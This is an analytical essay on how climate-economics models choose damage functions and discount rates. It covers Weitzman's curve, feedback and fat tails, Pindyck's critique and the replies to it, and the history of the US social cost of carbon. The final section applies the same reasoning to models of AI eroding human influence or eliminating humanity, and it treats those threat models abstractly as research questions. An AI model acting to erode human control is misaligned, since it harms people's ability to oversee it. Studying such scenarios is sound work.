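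Human physiology gives a reason to worry about 12°C of warming. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that 11°C to 12°C of global warming would push many places past that limit. More than half of today's population would live where, at least once a year, about six hours outside would kill even someone resting naked in the shade, soaked with water, in a gale. On the DICE-2023 curve, 12°C of warming halves output.

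These are good reasons to think that 6°C would be very bad and 12°C ruinous, but they don't imply a 50% or a 99% loss. Weitzman acknowledged that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations, and invited readers to substitute their own guesses. In an earlier draft under the same title, Weitzman (2010) wrote that above about 3°C "anybody's guess here is as good as mine".

The exponent of 6.754 looks like a measurement, but it follows from the two guesses:

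1. If half of output is left at 6°C, the denominator of the formula must be 2. The number 1 and the squared term make up 1.086 of this, so the new term must be 0.914.
2. If 1% is left at 12°C, the denominator must be 100. By the same subtraction, the new term must be about 98.66.
3. Doubling the warming therefore multiplies the new term by 98.66 / 0.914, or about 108. Since 2^6.754 is about 108, the exponent is 6.754.

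If Weitzman had guessed a 95% loss of output at 12°C instead of 99%, his curve would give about twice the loss at 3°C. The exponent would fall to 4.35, but the curve would still have to reach 50% at 6°C, so it would have to start rising earlier. The loss would go up from 2.9% to 6.2% at 3°C and from 9% to 16% at 4°C. A curve of this form can match DICE at 3°C and give a 50% loss at 6°C only if it is extremely steep in between.

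### How feedback magnifies errors

The damage also depends on how much the planet warms, and theory helps explain why high temperatures are hard to rule out. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Part of this warming comes from feedback. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that causes further warming.

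Suppose the carbon dioxide alone would cause 1°C of warming, and a fraction f of any warming returns as additional warming. The first degree then adds f degrees, those add f² degrees, and so on. The sum is

total change = first change / (1 − f)

The total is 2°C when f is 0.5 and 5°C when f is 0.8, and it grows without limit as f approaches 1.

An error in f has a lopsided effect on the total. If f is 0.8, give or take 0.1, the total could be as low as 3.3°C or as high as 10°C. The error also matters more when feedback is strong, because a small change in f changes the total by roughly 1/(1 − f)² times as much, which is 4 times when f is 0.5 and 25 times when f is 0.8. This applies to any reinforcing loop of this kind, including loops between the couplings in an AI model.

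Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used this formula in 2007 to explain why estimates of climate sensitivity have such a long upper tail. They assumed that f follows a normal distribution, so errors in either direction are equally likely. Pindyck reports that their fitted distribution has a mean of 0.797, a standard deviation of 0.0441 and a shift of 2.13. Climate sensitivity in degrees is therefore 1/(1 − f) − 2.13. The table shows the temperatures this formula gives and the damages that both damage functions predict for them.

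| Error in f | f | Climate sensitivity | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations too low | 0.709 | 1.3°C | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 standard deviation too low | 0.753 | 1.9°C | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| None | 0.797 | 2.8°C | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 standard deviation too high | 0.841 | 4.2°C | 6.0% | 10.6% |
| 2 standard deviations too high | 0.885 | 6.6°C | 15.0% | 64.4% |

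If the true f is one standard deviation above the mean, the sensitivity is 1.4°C higher, and if it is one below, the sensitivity is 0.9°C lower. The damage function makes this asymmetry larger. On Weitzman's curve, damage falls by about 2% of output if f is two standard deviations below the mean, but rises by 62% of output if f is two above.

The normal distribution is an assumption, and the upper tail depends on it. With these fitted values, there is a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds about 5.5°C. According to Pindyck, averaging the 22 published distributions that the IPCC surveyed in 2007 puts this 5% threshold at about 7°C. Weitzman reports that the median of the 22 individual thresholds is 6.4°C.

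Climate scientists have since narrowed the range. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, gives the IPCC's latest estimate as about 3°C, with a 90% range of 2°C to 5°C. The range is still lopsided, extending twice as far above the best estimate as below it.

Errors matter much less in a feedback loop that counteracts the initial change. In En-ROADS, a public climate simulator, climate damage slows economic growth, which reduces energy use and emissions. When Climate Interactive's *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023) added this loop to the simulator's baseline, world output in 2100 fell by 19% and warming fell from 3.6°C to about 3.3°C. Treated as a single loop, this corresponds to an f of about −0.08. If f were actually −0.16, warming would be 3.1°C, so a 100% error in f would change warming by only about 0.2°C.

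### Fat tails and the value of cutting emissions

A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly, as a power of the value. Weitzman showed that the data do little to distinguish the two. He fitted three distributions to the same two probabilities for climate sensitivity, a 50% chance that it exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C.

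| Climate sensitivity above | Thin tail (normal) | Intermediate (lognormal) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 1.9% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

In 2009 Weitzman had argued that a fat tail could dominate a whole cost-benefit calculation. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, works roughly as follows:

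1. Scientists don't know how widely climate sensitivity could vary, and have to estimate this from limited evidence. Uncertainty about the spread makes the tail fatter.
2. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer one is. In a common version, the harm is proportional to 1/C², where C is consumption. Cutting consumption to a tenth makes the harm 100 times as great, and there is no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
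3. Suppose that each further tenfold fall in consumption is only ten times less likely than the last. Each step then contributes ten times as much to the expected harm as the step before, and the total is infinite.

Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything they have to make the worst outcomes slightly less likely. If each step were instead 1,000 times less likely than the last, the contributions would shrink and their total would be finite.

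Nordhaus replied that the theorem makes a useful point about choosing distributions but holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He did not think these conditions described climate change.

Pindyck made a related objection in 2011, arguing that an extra dollar should not have unlimited value, however poor people become. Once an economist sets a limit, the expected harm is finite even with a fat tail, so a fat tail by itself need not imply that emission cuts are highly valuable, as Pindyck later wrote. Depending on the limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on emission cuts than a fat-tailed one, because it may give more weight to bad outcomes short of total ruin.

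The objection rules out the infinite result, but economists still have to decide where the limit should be. Weitzman's 2012 calculations show how much this choice can matter. In his simplified model, greenhouse gases settle at a fixed concentration, and all the damage arrives at once after 150 years and lasts for ever. Consumption grows by 2% a year, and he discounts future consumption at 6%. He caps warming at 18°C. He then calculates what share of consumption it would be worth giving up, now and for ever, to avoid climate change altogether.

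For a concentration equivalent to 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the answer is 42% with his own damage function and practically zero with the DICE quadratic. The table shows the results when he keeps his own damage function and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Base value | Alternatives, and the share worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Tail of climate sensitivity | Intermediate | Thin: 19%. Fat: 73% |
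| Highest possible warming | 18°C | 12°C: 9%. 24°C: 62% |
| Risk aversion | 3 | 2: 12%. 4: 78% |
| Yearly growth | 2% | 3%: 5%. 1%: 84% |
| Years until damage arrives | 150 | 200: 11%. 100: 75% |

Weitzman's curve reaches a 99% loss at 12°C, so capping the temperature there has the same effect as capping losses at 99%. The 18°C cap allows losses of up to 99.9%. In the second row, raising the cap from 12°C to 18°C increases the amount worth paying today from 9% to 42%. The result depends on whether a collapse of civilisation would leave 1% of consumption or 0.1%, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could settle that.

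Discounting matters just as much. When Weitzman used the preferences in Nordhaus's 2008 model, which discount future welfare by 1.5% a year and assume lower risk aversion, the 42% fell to about 1%. Without uncertainty, the two sets of preferences give nearly the same discount rate and policy advice.

Weitzman presented all this as a stress test and warned against reading the percentages as forecasts. Warming of 12°C would probably take thousands of years, but his model treats its effects as arriving after 150 years. He described his results' lack of robustness as his main robust finding. His criticism of the quadratic curve is more reliable than any of his own numbers. A model with that curve will recommend modest emission cuts almost regardless of how likely extreme warming is, because the 2008 version puts the loss from even 18°C of warming at less than half of consumption.

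### Swapping damage functions inside one model

Weitzman's model has no carbon cycle or emission policy, so other economists have put his curve, or similar ones, into full IAMs to see how it would affect practical advice.

In 2015 Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern ran DICE with three damage functions: its own quadratic, which cuts output by 4% at 4°C; Weitzman's curve; and a steeper version, which cuts output by 50% at 4°C. They also changed how damage affects growth. In one version of the model, part of the damage destroys capital, and in another, part of it reduces productivity, so losses last longer than in standard DICE. The table gives the best carbon price for 2015 in 2005 dollars, converted here to a price per tonne of carbon dioxide.

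| Damage function | Part of damage falls on capital | Part of damage falls on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| DICE quadratic | $21 | $32 |
| Weitzman's curve | $25 | $36 |
| 50% loss at 4°C | $49 | $64 |

Standard DICE gave a price of $12. The change in the growth model therefore had a larger effect than the switch to Weitzman's curve, which raised the price by only 13% to 20% even though it gives more than five times the quadratic's loss at 6°C. This is probably because the best policy keeps warming mostly in the range where the two curves are close, and because discounting shrinks later damage. Moving the 50% loss from 6°C to 4°C roughly doubled the price.

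The choice of damage curve matters more if nobody cuts emissions. In standard DICE, people in 2205 consume more than 15 times as much as in 2005 despite the warming. If warming damages productivity, the multiple falls to 11.4 under the quadratic curve and 5.8 under Weitzman's. Under a curve with a 50% loss at 4°C, consumption peaks before 2100 and ends up close to or below its present level.

In Nordhaus's version of DICE, the best path let warming reach 3.5°C in 2100, well above the limits in the Paris Agreement. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) updated the model's damage estimates, carbon cycle and treatment of heat, then ran it with many experts' views on how to weigh the welfare of future generations. The best path was consistent with the 2°C limit under about three-quarters of those views, and with the 1.5°C limit under a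 third. The median carbon dioxide price for 2020 was around $100 a ton, according to a press release on the German science news service idw.

This reversal came from the model behind the best-known argument against the Paris limits. But Hänsel and colleagues changed several parts of the model at once, so their main result does not show how much of the reversal came from the damage function.

Bjordal and colleagues varied only the damage function and the climate model, which makes their results easier to interpret. They combined the Nordhaus curve and the much steeper Howard and Sterner curve with two climate models, whose climate sensitivities were 2.5°C and 5.3°C. Changing the damage function altered the global loss slightly more than changing the climate model did. Russia gained and India lost in every combination, but some countries, such as Germany, could gain or lose. Germany's average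 temperature is just below the level at which output peaks in their model, so a little warming helps and more warming hurts.

#### Choosing a policy without choosing a curve

Rennels and colleagues looked for a policy that would do reasonably well whichever curve is right. They built their 100 model versions by combining five damage functions with five scenarios for population and growth, two climate models and two assumptions about when the world can start removing carbon dioxide from the air. They worked out the best policy for each version and then tested every policy in all 100.

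They ranked the policies by regret, or how far each fell short of the best policy for a given version. Suppose slow emission cuts cost society 1 unit if damage is mild and 20 if it is severe, while fast cuts cost 4 and 8. Slow cuts then have a regret of 0 if damage is mild and 12 if it is severe, while fast cuts have regrets of 3 and 0. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose fast cuts, but someone who is 90% sure that damage is mild and wants the lowest average cost will choose slow ones.

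Among the 100 policies, the one with the smallest maximum regret brought net emissions to zero in 2050. Warming under this policy peaked at 2.2°C on average, and at no more than 2.6°C in any version. Across all combinations of policies and versions, the average peak was 2.6°C and the highest was 5°C. When Rennels and colleagues instead treated all versions as equally likely and maximised average welfare, the resulting policy brought net emissions to zero nearly thirty years later.

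The difference arises because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes caused four times as much regret on average as an equal shortfall, and fifteen times as much in the worst case. Ranking policies by average regret instead of maximum regret also led to zero emissions in 2050, so the result does not come only from a focus on the worst case.

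### From the model to the world

Replacing a model's damage function shows what the model implies under the new one. If Weitzman's curve is right, and so is everything else in the version of DICE where damage also falls on capital, the best carbon price for 2015 was $25. Anyone can check this by rerunning the calculation. Such results help researchers decide what to study next. Dietz and Stern's prices suggest, for example, that it matters more whether losses persist, or whether disaster begins at 4°C, than exactly how bad 6°C would be.

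Running a damage curve through a model doesn't test whether the curve is right, though, so the $49 price is not evidence for the assumption that produced it. Dietz and Stern considered a 50% loss at 4°C no less plausible than DICE's 4% because the world has probably not been that warm for at least 10 million years.

A large number of model versions isn't evidence either. Two of the five damage functions that Rennels and colleagues used come from Howard and Sterner's meta-analysis, so 40 of the 100 versions depend on the same disputed data. None of the 100 uses Weitzman's curve. Ranking policies by maximum regret doesn't require a probability for each version, but somebody still has to choose the versions, and a single extreme one can change the ranking.

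If the same policy does well with every plausible damage function, a government can adopt it without knowing which one is right. Finding such a policy is probably the most valuable thing these experiments can offer. But the policy protects only against the uncertainties the researchers varied. All 100 versions take their basic equation for the cost of cutting emissions from the 2016 DICE model. If that equation is badly wrong, a policy could pass every test and still be a poor choice.

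## Pindyck's case that the models tell us very little, and the replies

Comparing many versions of a model is useful only if at least one of them resembles the real world. Pindyck doubts that any IAM does, at least in how it treats damage. His 2013 article drew replies from several economists who build or use these models. In outline, he argued:

1. No economic theory determines the shape of the damage function.
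2. No data show how an economy fares after large warming, so nobody can estimate the curve.
3. Modellers therefore calibrate it to a common belief that moderate warming causes small losses, and this belief comes partly from other IAMs.
4. Because modellers are free to choose the curve, the discount rate and other inputs, they can get almost any social cost of carbon (SCC).
5. Catastrophes matter most for policy, and a curve fitted to small losses contains no information about them.

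Most of his critics accept many of these points. They disagree that the models are therefore useless.

### Theory and data

Pindyck found support for his first point in the modellers' own descriptions. Tol introduced equations for FUND with the words "The assumed model is", and at one point called his model ad hoc. No one has supplied the missing theory since 2013. Physiology suggests that 12°C of warming would be ruinous, but it does not determine the losses at 4°C.

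Pindyck thought that theory favoured growth effects over level effects, because warming destroys some things permanently and money spent on sea walls and air conditioning cannot go to research or productive investment. He also cited the 2012 study by Dell, Jones and Olken as evidence. Newell and colleagues later found no statistically significant effect of temperature on growth rates, which weakens this part of his case.

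His critics were more hopeful about data. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, expected new research to produce much better damage functions. They pointed to studies of hot years and detailed work on individual harms. One team, for example, combined insurers' records of property values on the US East Coast with elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate the cost of higher seas and stronger storms. Metcalf and Stock thought it misguided to abandon IAMs just as such research was starting to grow quickly.

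Metcalf and Stock were right that the research would grow, and economists now know much more about how heat affects farms and poor countries. They also expected the uncertainty to narrow, but it has not narrowed for total damage, where published estimates still differ by a factor of about 20. Pindyck's 2013 claim that there are no data still holds for warming of 5°C.

### The circular anchor

Modellers who cannot estimate a curve still need an anchor point. According to Pindyck, most chose parameters that gave almost no loss at 1°C, a loss of 1% or 2% at 2°C, and 2% to 4% at 3°C or 4°C. Nordhaus supported his 2008 damage function with a statement in the IPCC's 2007 report that losses could be 1% to 5% of GDP at 4°C. Pindyck found that the IPCC had taken those numbers from its own survey of several IAMs, which he called "a bit circular".

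The 2008 version of DICE gives a loss of about 4% at 4°C, which is within the IPCC's range. That range came from similar models rather than measurements, so the match shows that Nordhaus agreed with other modelers but isn't evidence for the curve.

That particular circularity no longer matters much, because DICE-2023 uses a newer synthesis of damage studies. The general problem has lasted longer, since the meta-analyses reuse old estimates and DICE-2023 takes its allowance for tipping points from an IAM. Regressions of economic output on weather have weakened the charge. They have other faults, but they usually aren't circular, because they use national accounts and don't depend on what any modeller believed in the 1990s.

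### How much freedom the modeller has

Pindyck's main example of a modeller's freedom was the discount rate. In the simplest theory, it is

R = δ + ηg

where δ is the rate at which people discount future welfare just because it is in the future, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2 to match market returns. With growth of 2%, this gives a rate of 5.5%. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. With his growth rate of 1.3%, this gives 1.4%.

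Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $5 today at a discount rate of 5.5%, and about $249 at 1.4%. Nordhaus estimated an SCC of $11 a tonne in 2011, while Stern's analysis implied more than $200. Pindyck argued that each would have got roughly the other's answer with the other's inputs. He quoted a colleague's boast, "I can make a model tie my shoe laces," to illustrate how easily modellers can get the results they want.

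Pindyck went further in a later paper, *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), and called the choice of model largely irrelevant. He argued that once you decide on a discount rate, you more or less have your social cost of carbon, and the model is "almost a distraction".

This goes too far, because the choice of model does matter. Weyant (2014), in *Integrated assessment of climate change*, a review of the three models behind the official US figure, reports that even with similar inputs, DICE's results were about a quarter of PAGE's and four times FUND's. That puts PAGE about 16 times above FUND, a gap nearly as large as the one between Stern and Nordhaus. Metcalf and Stock trace FUND's low values to lower damage at every temperature. The choice of model therefore matters largely because it includes a choice of damage function, which is hardly reassuring given Pindyck's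 main complaint that modellers make those functions up.

A better reply is that institutions can limit the modeller's freedom. Metcalf and Stock treat the official SCC as a process of regular updates, with published methods, outside review and protection from political pressure. A government that fixes its discount rates in advance and publishes results for each one cannot quietly pick the rate that suits its policy. But a panel that follows every rule still has to choose a damage curve without knowing which one is right.

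### Catastrophes

Pindyck defined a catastrophe as a very large fall in human welfare, however much warming causes it, so moderate warming with unexpectedly severe effects would count. He thought the most likely outcomes would not cause enough damage to justify strict climate policy at ordinary discount rates, so the case for such a policy had to rest on the possibility of an unlikely catastrophe.

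The US government's working group tried to allow for bad outcomes by reporting the 95th percentile of its model runs alongside its central value. In the 2016 update, these were $123 and $42 a tonne. But in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (2015), an earlier draft of their article, Metcalf and Stock conceded that this was not a real treatment of catastrophe. The extreme runs combined very high climate sensitivity with the usual damage functions, so they projected a much hotter world but no more harm from each degree than the standard curve allowed. They did not properly account for mass extinction or the loss of the Greenland ice sheet.

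Metcalf and Stock also thought it was a mistake to look only at catastrophes, because ordinary warming will probably do serious harm in vulnerable countries within decades. Van der Wijst and colleagues and Bilal and Känzig later estimated large losses from ordinary warming, which supports their view. If either estimate is even roughly right, the case for strict policy does not depend on unlikely disasters. Pindyck's claim that we can learn little about catastrophes from the models still holds, but it is less clear that only catastrophes matter.

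### A false look of precision

In the 2015 paper, published in a journal in 2017, Pindyck added a charge about honesty, arguing that an IAM gives its author's opinions "a veneer of scientific legitimacy". Readers see many equations and a computer program, and few can tell which equations rest on evidence.

Pindyck compared this to the controversy over *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study that used computer simulations to warn that the world would soon run short of natural resources. The simulations mostly restated the modelers' assumptions with growth rates attached, and largely ignored how rising prices lead people to use less of a resource and find substitutes, but the use of a computer led people to trust them. Pindyck's references include Nordhaus's 1973 critique of that work, subtitled "Measurement Without Data". Pindyck did not consider IAMs as bad, since the modelers who build them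 do try to use climate science and economics, but he thought these modelers had oversold the results.

#### Why random draws do not help

Modellers often handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn values, and report the spread of results. Pindyck objected that nobody knows the right distributions, or even which equation the parameters belong in.

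Suppose a modeller thinks the loss at 3°C could be anything from 2% to 4%, and draws thousands of values from that range. A quadratic curve then gives a loss at 6°C of between 8% and 16%, with an average of 12%, while a cubic curve gives between 16% and 32%, with an average of 24%. If the modeller ran only the quadratic version, the reported range would look cautious but leave out almost all the losses the cubic version allows, however many values were drawn.

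The modeller could include both curves, but would then have to decide how likely each one is. Running several existing models together has a similar weakness. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the models tend to share approximations and data, so their errors may not cancel out.

#### What the models are good for

Weyant thinks Pindyck misunderstands the purpose of IAMs. People cannot solve dozens of interacting equations in their heads, so they use a model to work out what follows from a set of assumptions. He calls this "If…, then…" analysis. He credits IAMs with showing, among other things, how much cheaper it is to cut emissions when many countries take part, and what better technology would be worth. Many of these results compare ways of reaching the same emissions target, so an error in the damage function has little effect on them.

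Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, notes that Pindyck criticised only the small models that put a total value on damage. A second type represents energy systems and particular climate impacts in detail and need not add all the harm into one number. Weyant argues that much of the uncertainty in both types comes from incomplete science rather than from how people build the models.

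Nordhaus takes a similar position. According to Weyant, Nordhaus agreed in *Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon* (2014) with many of Pindyck's individual criticisms but not with his verdict on the models. In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (2017), Nordhaus adds that researchers increasingly need models that link separate fields as knowledge in each advances. Emissions depend on the economy and damage depends on the climate, so specialists who work alone will miss the interactions.

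These replies answer a somewhat different charge from the one Pindyck made. He accepted that early IAMs taught economists a lot about how the parts of the climate problem relate to each other, and he praised Nordhaus's use of DICE to explain climate change to students. But he objected to taking a carbon price from the model and calling it an estimate. Weyant himself describes the models' numbers as a good place to start thinking about policy but a poor place to finish. The two are therefore fairly close on the science, and differ more on whether policymakers can use a rough number without forgetting how rough it is.

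The record on that is mixed. The NGFS, a network of central banks, gave up its margin of caution in reliance on a paper that Nature later retracted, which is the kind of mistake Pindyck feared. But anyone can download DICE, change its damage curve and see how the results change, and many of its critics have done so. An expert's unexplained opinion would be harder to test in this way.

Pindyck has not persuaded the field to give up the models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) still calls them crucial tools and reviews more advanced ways of handling uncertainty, including methods for finding policies that are robust across several models. These methods address one of his complaints, that most IAMs ignored uncertainty or treated it crudely, but they can't be used to decide which damage functions to include.

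### Keeping the model and changing who sets its inputs

Howard and Sylvan agreed with Pindyck that the official SCC relied too much on a few people. Four economists had built the three models, and their damage functions largely reflected research from the 1990s. But Howard and Sylvan thought that replacing IAMs with expert opinion "throws the baby out with the bath water". Climate scientists know a fair amount about how emissions cause warming, and a model can use that knowledge to calculate how one extra tonne affects every later year, which few people could do in their heads.

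They therefore kept DICE but took its most doubtful inputs from their survey. When they used both the respondents' damage estimates and their discount rates, the social cost of carbon rose more than tenfold in most scenarios.

This addresses the complaint that one person's opinion determines the result, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the respondents had not observed an economy at 3°C of warming either.

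In a 2017 report to the working group, the US National Academies proposed a more thorough reform that would replace the three complete models with four modules, for population and the economy, the climate, damages, and discounting. Specialists in each field could then build and review their own module, and the government could update one without waiting for the others. For damages, the Academies wanted results by region and sector, a clear account of the studies behind each result, and explicit estimates of uncertainty.

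This is probably the best practical answer to Pindyck's complaint about black boxes. A reader can see which study produced the estimate for crops or heat deaths, and can reject that study without rejecting the rest. It also makes circularity easier to spot. However, a damages module still has to extrapolate, and it leaves out any harm that nobody has studied.

### Pindyck's alternative

Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* argues that people who cite Pindyck as a reason to discard the SCC ignore his conclusion that ignorance does not justify delay. Weyant found it odd that Pindyck's starting point for a carbon tax, the government's estimate of $21 or $33, came from the models he had just condemned. Pindyck described the figure only as politically acceptable, but his choice is still a little awkward.

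Pindyck's comparison of climate policy to insurance gives a reason to act, but it does not show how much to spend. Economists disagree about whether uncertainty calls for stronger action in general. Metcalf and Stock cite William Brainard's 1967 finding that a central bank unsure of its policy's effects should act more cautiously, and a 2002 paper by Marc Giannoni in which uncertainty about the model called for a stronger response. The answer depends on which mistake would be worse. For climate, Rennels and colleagues found that emitting too much caused far more regret than emitting too little, but they needed 100 versions of an IAM to show this.

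For the amount, Pindyck turned to experts' views of catastrophe and drew an analogy with the Cold War. Nobody had data or a reliable model for estimating the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so analysts considered plausible events and probabilities. He thought this still helped them judge the value of arms control.

His 2015 paper gives an example in which climate change has a 20% chance of reducing GDP by 10% in 50 years, a 10% chance of reducing it by 30%, and a 5% chance of halving it. The expected loss is

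0.20 × 10% + 0.10 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5% of GDP

If an expert thinks the chance of the worst outcome is 10% instead of 5%, the expected loss rises to 10% of GDP, and the SCC rises by a third. It is hard to think of evidence that would show which probability is right. The expert must also estimate the emission cuts that would prevent the disaster, which requires at least a mental model of the climate.

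Pindyck conceded most of this. He called his own calculation a "model", and he did not mind if experts based their opinions on IAMs. But basing those opinions on IAMs brings back the circularity he had complained about. Metcalf and Stock asked what would happen if a panel had to avoid IAMs altogether, and why its members should be allowed a spreadsheet but not DICE. They also doubted that courts would accept an official number from experts who had been forbidden to use a standard scientific tool.

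The results of Pindyck's own survey depended heavily on whose answers he counted, so his objection that the analyst's choices determine the answer applies to his method too. But his method's choices all fit on one page, and anyone can see that the result depends on a guess about the chance of disaster, whereas a reader of DICE has to know to check ψ₂. Pindyck's method may be enough for a government that wants a rough value for a carbon tax, but an agency that needs to know how the harm from a tonne of emissions changes between 2030 and 2050 will need something more like an IAM.

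### Setting the target first

Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, shared much of Pindyck's criticism but drew a different conclusion. They argued for what they call the guardrail approach, in which the world first agrees on a temperature limit and then uses economics to find the best way of staying below it.

Their main reason is deep uncertainty, in which people cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each one a probability. Standard IAMs calculate which policy has the highest expected welfare, which requires those probabilities. They argue that better damage data would not solve this, because warming is taking the economy outside the conditions that produced the data.

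Under the guardrail approach, people first rule out every path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and only then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Governments already treat some other risks this way. For example, they can set a legal alcohol limit for drivers without calculating the best amount to drink before each journey.

In a model such as DICE, the modeller only has to add a constraint that greenhouse gas concentrations never exceed a certain level, and then find the best path that satisfies it. If the limit is strict, the carbon price depends mainly on the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage function has little influence. This is an advantage because we can observe what a power station or an electric car costs today, but not the damage at 4°C.

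But Stern and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained model cannot supply the target. They rely on the judgement behind the 2015 Paris Agreement, that warming above 2°C carries a significant risk of extremely bad outcomes and that the world can avoid it at moderate cost. Anyone who accepts this is in effect assuming that losses become intolerable somewhere beyond the limit, which is a much looser assumption about damage than a curve.

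The judgement about cost is also open to dispute. Stern and colleagues quote Nordhaus's statement that a 1.5°C limit is "essentially infeasible" in DICE, and disagree with him about how expensive strict limits would be.

A fixed limit also gives little guidance once the world is about to pass it. At the current pace, the underlying warming trend will reach 1.5°C around 2030. Governments will then have to decide whether to aim for 1.7°C or 2°C, or to overshoot and remove carbon dioxide later. To choose sensibly, they need a rough estimate of how much worse each tenth of a degree would be, which a damage function is supposed to provide. The target-first approach works best while the limit is well within reach and most people agree on it.

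### The number the US government used

While economists argued, US agencies had to put a value on reducing carbon dioxide emissions in their cost-benefit analyses. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel-economy standards decided that this value was too uncertain to include. A federal appeals court rejected that decision in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero".

Agencies then came up with their own figures. Metcalf and Stock recount that the fuel-economy agency first proposed $7 a tonne, the average of a global estimate of $14 and a domestic estimate of zero. Five months later it used $33 for global harm and $2 for harm within the United States. The EPA reported global values of $40 and $68 that same year, although both agencies' later estimates drew on the same review by Tol.

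To end the confusion, the government set up the working group that produced the $21 estimate Pindyck criticised. The group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND on five scenarios, with 10,000 values of climate sensitivity for each scenario, which made 150,000 runs for every discount rate. It gave each model equal weight and used the average at a 3% discount rate as its central value.

The table shows how the central figure changed. The amounts are not strictly comparable, because the harm from a tonne rises over time and the later figures include inflation.

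| Year published | SCC per tonne | Year of emission | Dollars of | How the government set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 2010 | 2007 | Three IAMs, 3% discount rate |
| 2013 | $33 | 2010 | 2007 | Same method, updated models |
| 2016 | $42 | 2020 | 2007 | Same method, further updates |
| 2021 | $51 | 2020 | 2020 | The 2016 figure, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | 2020 | 2020 | EPA's separate modules, 2% discount rate |

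The first Trump administration disbanded the working group in 2017 and counted mainly the harm within the United States. Stern and colleagues report that the administration reduced the SCC to $8 for a tonne emitted in 2030 and used such numbers to justify weaker rules for coal-fired power stations. The Biden administration brought back the working group and its global figure in 2021.

The EPA's $190 estimate followed the National Academies' plan and combined three sets of damage estimates, including one from Howard and Sterner's meta-analysis. At a 2.5% discount rate, the EPA's figure was $120, while the working group's method gave about $76 in the same year's dollars. The new modules therefore raised the SCC by roughly 60% at a similar discount rate. Most of the rest of the increase from $51 to $190 came from lowering the central discount rate from 3% to 2%, much as Pindyck would have predicted.

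For a long time the SCC mattered less than the argument about it suggests. Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2015 that, as far as they knew, it had never decided the outcome of a major regulation. The EPA's plan to limit emissions from power stations, for example, would have passed its cost-benefit test with an SCC of zero, because it also reduced harmful soot. But in 2014 a judge cancelled the expansion of a coal mine in Colorado, partly because officials had left out the climate costs even though the SCC was available.

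In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. His executive order said the SCC had "a poor basis in empirical science". Pindyck had made a similar complaint, but he wanted a carbon tax. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly required it. That instruction still appears to be in force in late 2026, so most federal analyses again treat the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide as zero.

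## How models of AI and human influence set their couplings

Climate economists have argued over one damage coefficient for thirty years, even with a few dozen published loss estimates to draw on. A model of AI and human influence needs many couplings, and nobody has published an estimate for most of them. Some authors therefore describe the couplings only in words. Others write equations and choose illustrative values, and a few take their numbers from data.

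### From words to equations

Kulveit and colleagues give the direction of each link but not its strength. For example, they argue that firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task will stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely. That is plausible, but the outcome depends on how strong the loop is. Suppose people initially lose 10% of their influence. By the feedback formula used for climate sensitivity, the total loss is 12.5% if each loss causes a further loss a fifth as large, and 100% if the further loss is nine-tenths as large. The argument is consistent with both results. If the organised resistance that Jedlička expects is stronger than the reinforcement, the total loss is less than 10%.

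Stating the argument mathematically does not determine how strong its couplings are. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes an index of human influence over culture that is a weighted sum of four parts, including the share of widely consumed works that people create and the share of curation decisions that people make. Sahoo leaves the weights to citizens' assemblies. This is reasonable for a policy target, but two assemblies could choose different weights and report different trends from the same facts.

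Theory can at least show which quantities are worth measuring. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that compete to reproduce and sometimes fail together. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems are more likely to recover from these failures, so selection can favour helpfulness. In the basic version of the model, this stops working if people are too poor at telling helpful systems from others, or if AI systems can restore themselves too easily. Lo and Zhao also find that if AI cannot recover without people, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, so AI cannot drive that population to zero. Both results depend on how much AI relies on human repair, which makes that reliance worth measuring, but the model does not estimate it.

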